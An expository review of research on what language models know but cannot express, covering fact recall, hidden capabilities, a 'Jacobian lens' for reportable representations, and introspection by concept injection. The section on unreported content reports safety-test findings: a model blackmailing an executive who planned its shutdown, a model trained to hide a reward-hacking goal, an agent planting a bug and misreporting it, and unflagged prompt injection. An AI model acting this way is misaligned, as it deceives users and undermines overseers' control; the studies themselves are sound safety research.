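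Large commercial models are moderately worse at recalling facts in reverse. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when asked in the direction of the original text, and 74 per cent in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, none of the models did worse on the reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the link in both directions but fail to recall it. However, the forward link alone could explain the multiple-choice result. For example, if a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is among the options, it can get from Oasis to the Boardwalk in the direction it learned, without a link from the club to the band.

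### Abilities that appear before prompts can trigger them

The stage of training matters too. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) trained small image-generating diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data. With a plain prompt, models from some of the five training runs could draw small blue circles after about 8,000 steps, and the others never could. But when the researchers strengthened the component for "blue" inside the model, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Prompting for an exaggerated blue worked from about the same point. Nothing they tried worked before then, which suggests that the interventions revealed an ability the models already had.

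They then took the part of a finished model that turns the prompt into internal numbers and put it into earlier versions of the same model. With this change, versions from about the point in training when the other interventions started to work could follow plain prompts. These versions could already draw small blue circles but lacked a good connection from the prompt to that ability. A model trained on photographs of faces never learned to draw women with hats from a plain prompt in 2 million steps, though an intervention could make it do so.

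A similar delay can occur in a language model's output. *Learning to Read Out* finds that the vectors Pythia uses to score words reorganise between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, when the hidden states already encode information that the outputs do not yet show. In models with 31 million parameters, making only these vectors learn faster closed the gap sooner and had little effect on the model's final quality. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could extract the right answers for all eight of its tasks before the models could produce them, but warns that a probe may learn a step that the model has not learned.

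This only partly resembles Karmiloff-Smith's claim that mastery comes before access. The children she studied were already succeeding when their knowledge began to change form, whereas Park's models failed until an experimenter intervened. The models eventually became able to follow an ordinary instruction, which falls far short of explaining what they were doing. The swap also suggests that the ability only had to be better connected to the prompt, not re-encoded.

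Allen-Zhu and Li's models are a better test of Karmiloff-Smith's account because they did master something. They could reproduce the biographies, yet hundreds of passes over the same text did not enable them to answer questions about the facts. If mastery were enough to make knowledge accessible, they should have been able to answer. Varying the text worked, and so did including questions early in training, but both changes came from outside the model. This counts against Karmiloff-Smith's account as applied to small language models, though she might reply that a memorised biography is not the kind of skill she had in mind.

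### Missing facts and failed recall in large models

Calderon and colleagues tried to measure both failures in models whose training data they could not see. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them.

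Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6 per cent of the stored popular facts but only 63.3 per cent of the stored rare ones.

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if it passed either of two easy tests, but it counted as known only if it passed all four harder ones, so a fact the model had learned only weakly would often count as stored but not as known. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) describes how a model that has to fit many facts into limited memory may store some too imprecisely to recall them correctly. A hundred words of context could make up for that imprecision, and whether this is a failure of storage or of recall is partly a matter of definition.

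A much smaller cue also helps. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. They excluded one-token answers because the cue would have given the whole answer. The cue corrected 40 to 50 per cent of each model's errors, except in the three weakest models, where it corrected as little as a fifth. The share did not shrink in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

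The cue narrows down the possible answers, so some of these corrections may be lucky guesses. To address this, Sok and colleagues compared right and wrong openings of the same type to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right openings more confidently, which is evidence that they recognised them. But they could rarely produce the right opening on their own, because they assigned a higher probability to their own wrong one.

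A model can store and recall a fact but seem to have forgotten it because of how it presents the answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before specialised training but that an automatic marker scored as incorrect afterwards. In 77.3 per cent of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90 per cent of the answers.

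In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced facts to the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose full training data is public. They wrote four-option questions about things whose names appear very often in that data and things whose names appear exactly once.

| Model | Accuracy, frequent names | Accuracy, names that appear once | Probe, names that appear once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 84.3% |
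| OLMo 2 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 82.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 84.3% |

Ye and colleagues interpret the difference between 84 and 54 per cent in the smallest model as knowledge that the model encodes but fails to express. This interpretation is not safe, because the probe only sorts the model's answers into right and wrong and so may be detecting doubt. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are not directly comparable and rely on how each one ranks across conditions, but this does not rule out that the probe is detecting doubt.

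The better evidence is that five worked examples raised the 7B model's accuracy on names that appear once from 53.6 to 63.3 per cent, but raised its accuracy on questions about events after its training by only 2 to 4 points. Examples seem to help a model retrieve facts it has stored, and to do little when it hasn't stored them. The 32B model gained nothing from examples on the rare names, perhaps because it was already retrieving most of what it could.

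### Written reasoning as an aid to recall

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning helps models answer even questions that don't require several steps of logic, such as who the tenth king of Nepal was. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, and gave each model up to 100 attempts per question. Reasoning increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once, in some cases almost doubling it. Simple questions benefited about as much as complex ones.

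Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a set of hard factual questions, the model's single-attempt accuracy was 26.2 per cent with this filler, up from 20.6 per cent without reasoning. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse, and no amount of it fully matched real reasoning.

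The content of the reasoning helps too. The model named the wrong king without reasoning, but reached the right one, Birendra, when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from such reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length, so recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve.

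False facts in the reasoning make the final answer less likely to be right. The answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was wrong. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

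Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made the models more consistently correct, which is evidence against more varied guessing as the reason that 100 attempts with reasoning find more right answers. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models built for reasoning had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 per cent of those they had not stored. It also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

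Ye and colleagues found no such benefit in OLMo 2. Asking the 7B model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on facts from web pages from 70.1 to 66.3 per cent, and hardly changed the 32B model's. Their questions were multiple-choice, so the models only had to recognise the answer, and OLMo 2 has had less training in extended reasoning than Gemini or GPT-5. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) aimed such training at recall by rewarding a model for reasoning its way to correct trivia answers. Its trivia score rose by 9.9 per cent, but its score on SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions, rose by only 0.6 per cent.

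### Which training conditions matter, and for what size of model

The training method with the strongest evidence is stating a fact in several wordings and orders, which makes it retrievable by name. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this by changing only the training data in models of 124 to 682 million parameters, and they report similar results at a billion. Including questions early in training also helped at this scale. Training to predict the missing end of a fact let models of up to 4 billion parameters answer reversed questions.

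In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, facts about frequently mentioned things appear easier to retrieve. Ye and colleagues did not manipulate frequency, and people also describe frequently mentioned things in more ways, so the effects of frequency and variety are hard to separate. The OLMo models still did far better than chance on names that appear only once, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's model could hardly use a fact from a single biography. Multiple-choice questions are easier, which explains some of the difference. The celebrity effect may explain more, since the web has many pages that describe the same people and places in different words.

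Larger models mainly store more facts. The share of facts that Calderon and colleagues could not find in the model fell from 85 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 23 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter version, while failures of recall became more common. Nobody has published an experiment that varies the training data of the largest commercial models, so the claim that the same conditions matter for them is based on how they answer questions.

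## Which internal representations a model can put into words

A hidden state holds many kinds of information, such as the language of a passage, the grammar of a sentence and the length of the current line. A model can report only some of this information, even when it uses all of it. Researchers at Anthropic used a theory of human consciousness to look for the part that a model can put into words.

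### A shared workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, specialised systems, such as those for vision and movement, do most of the brain's work in parallel and largely independently. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of these systems. The systems that produce speech receive it too, so people can usually report what they are conscious of.

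Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe two signs of this workspace in the brain. The first is *ignition*, in which activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself once a stimulus is strong enough to reach awareness. A slightly weaker stimulus causes only brief local activity. The second is the workspace's very limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

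In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something in Claude with the same functions. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists five. The model should be able to report what is in the workspace, put things there on request, reason with them and use them in many different tasks, while routine processing continues without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues study only which information is available for report and reasoning, and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

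### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues started from the first of these functions. They reasoned that if a model is able to report a concept, then strengthening that concept in a hidden state should make the model more likely to say the matching word, either immediately or later. To find the directions that have this effect, they computed for each layer $\ell$

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\;i \le j}{\mathrm{average}}\;\frac{\partial z^{(j)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(i)}}$$

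Here $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, and $z^{(j)}$ is the last hidden state at position $j$, where $j \ge i$. The fraction is a *Jacobian*, a table showing how much a slight change in each number in $h_\ell^{(i)}$ changes each number in $z^{(j)}$. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 short passages of text.

The averaging separates a concept's general effect on what a model says from its effect in one context. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer "left" if an animal is a bird. In that prompt, strengthening the direction for "bird" makes "left" more likely. In most other texts, it tends to make "bird" more likely at some point, but not "left". Averaging over many texts therefore keeps the effect on "bird" and mostly removes the effect on "left".

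The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses this table to turn a hidden state into a ranked list of words:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ contains the vectors the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary, and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling the model normally applies before scoring. Applying the lens amounts to replacing all the remaining layers with their average effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

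An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out $J_\ell$ and scores the hidden state directly. It works reasonably well in late layers but mostly produces noise in earlier ones, where the model represents things in different coordinates. The *tuned lens* learns a translation for each layer that best predicts the model's final output, so it tends to list the answer too early and miss the steps that lead to it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew what concepts the model had to work out before answering. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six.

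At each layer $\ell$, every token has a J-lens vector, which is the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than numbers in a hidden state, so a large enough combination of these vectors could produce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of sums of positive multiples of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest point in this set, and it accounts for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in hidden states. The words in it make sense from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. In earlier layers they are mostly noise, and in later layers they mainly predict the next token.

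### Whether reports depend on the J-space

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens listed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

In a second test, adapted from earlier concept-injection studies, the experimenters told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected. When they began its reply with a claim to have detected something, its most likely choice was "elephant", which the lens had already listed while the model was reading the question. Injecting the vector for "lightning" into the question made the model name lightning instead. The model did not say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the vector made the word available without forcing the model to say it. When the experimenters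 supply the claim of detection, the test shows only which concept the model names, not whether it can tell that anything was injected.

These results are not very surprising, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. Other directions for a concept, outside the J-space, might produce a report equally well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each concept without the lens, by recording the hidden state after "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance (roughly, its share of the squared length).

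They repeated the sport test and others like it with the J-space part and the remainder separately, scaling every change to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. This is easier than changing the answer itself. The J-space part also produced many more reports than the remainder in the injection test.

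Even the remainder's 5 per cent might have been an indirect effect, if later layers detected the concept and wrote it into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by *clamping*. They recorded how active the concept's J-lens vectors were in a normal run, then held them at those values at every layer and position while they swapped the remainder. With the vectors clamped, the swap had no effect, and the effect of injecting the remainder fell almost to zero.

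Scaling the two parts to equal strength may overstate the influence of the J-space part, which is normally much smaller than the other. The clamping result avoids this problem because it keeps the J-space at its normal strength. It shows that the rest of the concept vector affects reports almost entirely through the J-space.

### Writing in Spanish and measuring a line

Two further experiments are the most useful for understanding implicit knowledge because they compare reporting information with using it. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" throughout the question about the passage.

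| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence interrupts the Spanish) | Yes | Yes |

All of these tasks require information about the language, but only the first three depended on the J-space. The lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all of them. A representation can therefore be in the J-space, available for report, while the model performs a task without using it there. However, the swap was applied at the question, not the passage, so the model could still have drawn the language from the J-space at the passage when it continued the text.

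The second experiment closes this gap by making the swap at every position. To continue text with a fixed line width, language models have to track how many characters are already on the line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and asked it to continue the text, say how long the line is, or give the first letter of that number written as a word.

When the model only had to continue one of these passages, it broke the line in about the right place, and the J-lens listed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. Replacing every J-lens vector for a number in the forties with the vector for the matching number in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, the lens listed numbers at twenty positions and the model answered "46". The same swap changed its answer to "65". When asked for the first letter of that number, the model answered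 "F", and the swap changed this to "S", the correct first letter for any number in the sixties. The lens listed numbers at even more positions in this task, although the model never had to write one.

The line-count experiment shows that whether information is in a reportable form can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues compare the line count with blindsight, but the comparison is loose because Claude gives the count when asked. For the same reason, the count is not implicit knowledge in the sense used here.

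This is closer to Karmiloff-Smith's theory than anything in the studies of stored facts. The line-breaking procedure works without the J-space, and a version of the count that other processes can use appears when a question requires it. But in her theory the mind makes such copies over years, after mastery, whereas Claude makes the count available within a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues have also not identified what brings information into the J-space, so the model may recompute the count for the question instead of copying it.

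Grammar follows the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the word, the model answered "unacceptable", and the lens did not list "adjective" at any point in the passage. When asked for the word's part of speech, the model answered correctly, and the lens listed words for "adjective" at three positions. The same happened with verb tense, British spelling and several other properties. The passage was the same for both questions, so the question must have made the difference. These comparisons involved no swaps, so on their own they show only where the labels appear.

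Another comparison helps explain why a successful probe is poor evidence that a model can report something. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The instruction made "python" much stronger in the J-space. They also trained a probe to recognise Python code and removed the probe's J-space part. What remained of the probe responded to real Python code but hardly to the instruction. Conversely, sentences in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, but the word "past" ranked far down the lens's list.

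### Steps on the way to an answer

The definition of the J-space does not guarantee that a model reasons with it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with *two-hop* questions, which require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to infer that the animal is a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. When they swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

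They then did the same split, into a J-space part and a remainder, on a probe for the intermediate concept. They built this probe from other prompts that implied the same concept. The table compares the results with those for verbal report.

| What they swapped | Report: new item in the five most likely answers | Two-hop questions: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
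| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The remainder affected reasoning more than it affected reports, but most of its effect again disappeared when the J-space was held fixed. So the representations the model uses for its reports also carry much of its unspoken reasoning on these questions.

A single swap can also affect several kinds of question. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model gave the capital, language and continent of China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Swaps mostly failed for concepts that were already weak in the J-space, so there is good evidence only for some subjects that one representation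 serves every purpose.

The J-space can contain the results of a calculation without the calculation itself. When a model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 or 42 with another number changed the answer to match the new number. Replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model adds these two numbers outside the J-space and only their sum enters it.

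If Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a similar way, it may have been unable to describe its method because it could report the total but not the two routes that produced it. Dehaene and Naccache make the same connection, though they note that there is still little evidence for it. The calculation is a single example from a newer model, but it agrees with Ericsson and Simon's account of people doing mental arithmetic.

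### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors from Sonnet 4.5 at every position across a range of layers. They kept any vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply block its answer. The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Under the heaviest version of the intervention, its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and answering open trivia questions.

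The contrast between multiple-choice and open questions resembles the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. But J-lens vectors also make words more likely later in a text, and sparing the next token does not protect those later words. Some of the damage to summaries and translations could therefore come from making words harder for the model to produce rather than from disrupting its reasoning.

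School maths problems provide better evidence about reasoning. On these problems, removing the J-space harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer straight away. Gurnee and colleagues think that when the model writes the steps down, it doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

The intervention also made Claude use flatter and more mechanical language when asked for its stream of consciousness. Its description of a person waiting for bad news changed in the same way, so the change is not evidence that its descriptions of itself had been accurate.

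### Reportable but unreported

A model may have something in its J-space and never mention it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.5 ran a web search and received false results claiming that the company had disbanded a research team. Its reply ignored them. As it read the results, the lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The last word probably refers to *prompt injection*, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. The model seems to have recognized the deception without telling the user.

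In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and the executive's plan to shut it down. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for these and similar words, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Part of this effect may come from the written reasoning, because a model that is less able to write "this is a test" may reason differently afterwards.

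The lens also revealed signs of a goal that researchers had trained a model to conceal. The model had learned to exploit biases in the automated scoring used to train it. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a version of the model without the hidden goal. In cases like these, the information is already in a form the model could put into words, so something else prevents an honest report.

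### Training what a model would say if asked

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*.

They had Haiku 4.5 complete part of each of 10,000 tasks, then interrupted it with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the training answers, they showed Haiku a selection of Anthropic's written principles and asked it to reflect on the task in light of them. They left the principles out of the training examples and trained the model only on the words of the reflection, not on how it carried out the task.

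In the tests that followed, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one test, the model wrote a progress report for each of 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. The average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after, on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The other test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as by exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees. On a similar scale, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

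Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more common in the J-space, even before the model began its reply. On the fabricated bugs, removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's score from 0.07 back to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25, so it did not make every model less honest. The result was less clear on the role-plays, where removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

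The improvement in honesty only modestly supports the idea that a model uses the same representations to report and to reason. The training text discussed honesty in the middle of realistic tasks, and many theories of how models learn would predict that some of this carries over to behaviour. The removal experiment is more specific evidence, because it links the change in behaviour to the vectors for the words the model had learned to say.

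The experiment also suggests that explanations can change behavior as well as reflect it. In Karmiloff-Smith's account, children's explanations reflect changes in their knowledge but do not cause them. Here, training a model to explain itself changed what it did. However, the reflections were about how the model ought to act, not about how it had worked something out, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to describe its own methods this way.

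### What the lens misses

Anthropic published invited replies from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Several of the replies discuss the fact that the lens can list only single tokens, a limitation Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge. In the email test, for example, "blackmail" appeared only as "black".

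Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the hidden states from passages that stop just before the word. By replacing the resulting vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", they could change a composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German, which they could not do with the original lens. Like the tuned lens, this version sometimes lists the final answer too early.

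Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI, distinguish the J-space from the model's real workspace, if it has one, which they call the W-space. The W-space might have one representation for "dog" where the J-space has several, for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". It might also separate a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to, a distinction no single token can express. The two spaces would then only partly overlap.

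This makes a word's absence from the lens harder to interpret. The swaps for numbers may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or because it represents them in the workspace in a form the lens does not detect. This ambiguity affects the line-length experiment less, because the lens did show numbers for the same passages when the question required them. But when the model is only breaking lines, it could be tracking something that has no convenient word, such as how much room is left on the line.

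### A workspace or a working memory

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is convinced the lens has found something important but thinks a simpler idea can explain it. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep intermediate results somewhere in its hidden states. Many parts of the network may need the same result, so representing each concept in one consistent way is efficient. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", for example, it retrieves "basketball" whether or not a question about sport follows. One common use of a concept is to say its name, which would explain why these representations correspond to output words. Nanda calls this a working memory, and considers the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting of the paper's claims.

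Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for the two-hop swaps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with the fact that the answer is a capital city, rather than going from champagne to France and then to Paris. Swapping "France" would then change the answer only because the vectors for "France" and "Paris" have something in common. Gurnee and colleagues had tested a related possibility by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer at different layers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as expected if the model works out the country first. Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude. On some prompts given to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation may still be right for those prompts.

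Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the work, call it a landmark but were not satisfied that it showed ignition. In response to their questions, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, it switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. This resembles ignition, but it is not special to the J-space, because the part of the hidden state outside the J-space also began to switch sharply, only slightly later.

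Dehaene and Naccache also thought the J-space held too much to resemble the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues had estimated that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, while people can usually keep three or four things in mind. But several vectors can describe the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and one or two at any single layer. Asking the model to think of citrus fruits while silently doing a sum reduced how often the answer appeared in the J-space, from 95 to 72 per cent of trials. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a limited capacity, but not necessarily one like that of the human workspace. They also contrast the brain's workspace, which keeps itself active through loops, with a transformer, which passes information through its layers in one direction and can return to a thought only through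 later tokens.

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that can be conflated under the term "global workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised systems in the way Baars's theory describes. They think the evidence strongly supports the first claim and is suggestive but inconclusive for the second.

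The best evidence for shared mechanisms comes from *attention heads*, the components that move information between token positions. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 per cent of heads that were best at copying J-lens vectors, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues reply that the heads were selected by their average performance, so each might carry only some of the J-space. Even so, the experiment shows that reporting an injected concept largely depends on these heads, which is enough for the question of what a model can report.

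### Evidence from other models

Gurnee and colleagues made all their measurements on Anthropic's own models, mostly Sonnet 4.5. The measurements include the comparison of the two parts of a concept, the Spanish and line-length experiments, the effects of removing the J-space, and the reflection training. Outsiders cannot inspect these models' hidden states, but Anthropic released code for applying the lens to open models.

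Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the J-space is probably not unique to Claude. Nanda's team also found that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's J-space when the model read ambiguous sentences, and early evidence suggests that these tokens help the model interpret the sentences. Nanda is less convinced by the finer details of the J-space's structure and suspects that some may not hold for other models. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a Claude model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so assistant training did not create it. They do not know when it first appears, or whether much smaller models have one.

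## Whether models can observe their own internal states

Gurnee and colleagues injected the vector for "lightning" into Claude, and it named lightning, but only after they had started its reply with a claim that it had detected something. A model that can observe its own states should make that claim without help, and should not make it when nothing has been injected.

### Introspection and privileged access

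*Introspection* is the ability to learn about one's own mental states from the inside. Many philosophers think it gives people *privileged access*, a way of knowing their own states that nobody else has. You can tell you are hungry without observing your own behavior, while other people have to infer it from what you do and say. A language model's self-report shows privileged access if it depends on internal states that an outsider could not infer from the visible text.

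*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a less demanding standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes a sentence and then correctly reports its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks each token. Later tests by Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), recounted in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), found that the report depended on the style of the sentence. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and a different model could guess the temperature from the same text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore count a process as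 introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report of its state must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading what it has just written. The report must also rest on a *metacognitive representation*, which means the model has registered that it is in the state rather than merely being in it.

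The fourth condition is the most difficult. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating units that make it say "love". It begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The report is true and the state caused it, but nothing in the model recognised the state before the word came out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a similar requirement, noting that everything a model does depends on its hidden states, yet nobody thinks a model introspects when it labels a film review as positive. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state grew too large could detect tampering reliably without representing the state as a state.

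### Injecting a thought

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words from Claude's hidden states, using the same "Tell me about" method as Gurnee and colleagues. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a word's vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent and the model first said it had noticed something, then correctly named the concept.

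Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected concepts in later layers, the model sometimes reported them only after it had started talking about them. In one reply, it wrote "my typical amphitheaters" and then remarked that this was odd.

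Detection also depended on the strength of the injection. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Strengths of 2 and 4, on Lindsey's scale, worked best, but even then most trials failed. A denial could also mention the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

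The yes-or-no question is meant to deal with the "love" problem. A vector for bread might make a model say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say it has detected an injected thought. Injections might make models more likely to say "yes" in general, but when Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions with the answer "no", "yes" answers did not increase. The model might also claim a detection so that it can go on to talk about bread. When Lindsey's prompt also invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18 per cent of injections. Random vectors had to be much stronger before the model detected any, and at that strength it detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

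In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injections to the model. He wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked about it in the next turn. The model typically said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own choice. The model seems to use its earlier hidden states to judge whether it meant to say something, which is closer to a natural use of introspection.

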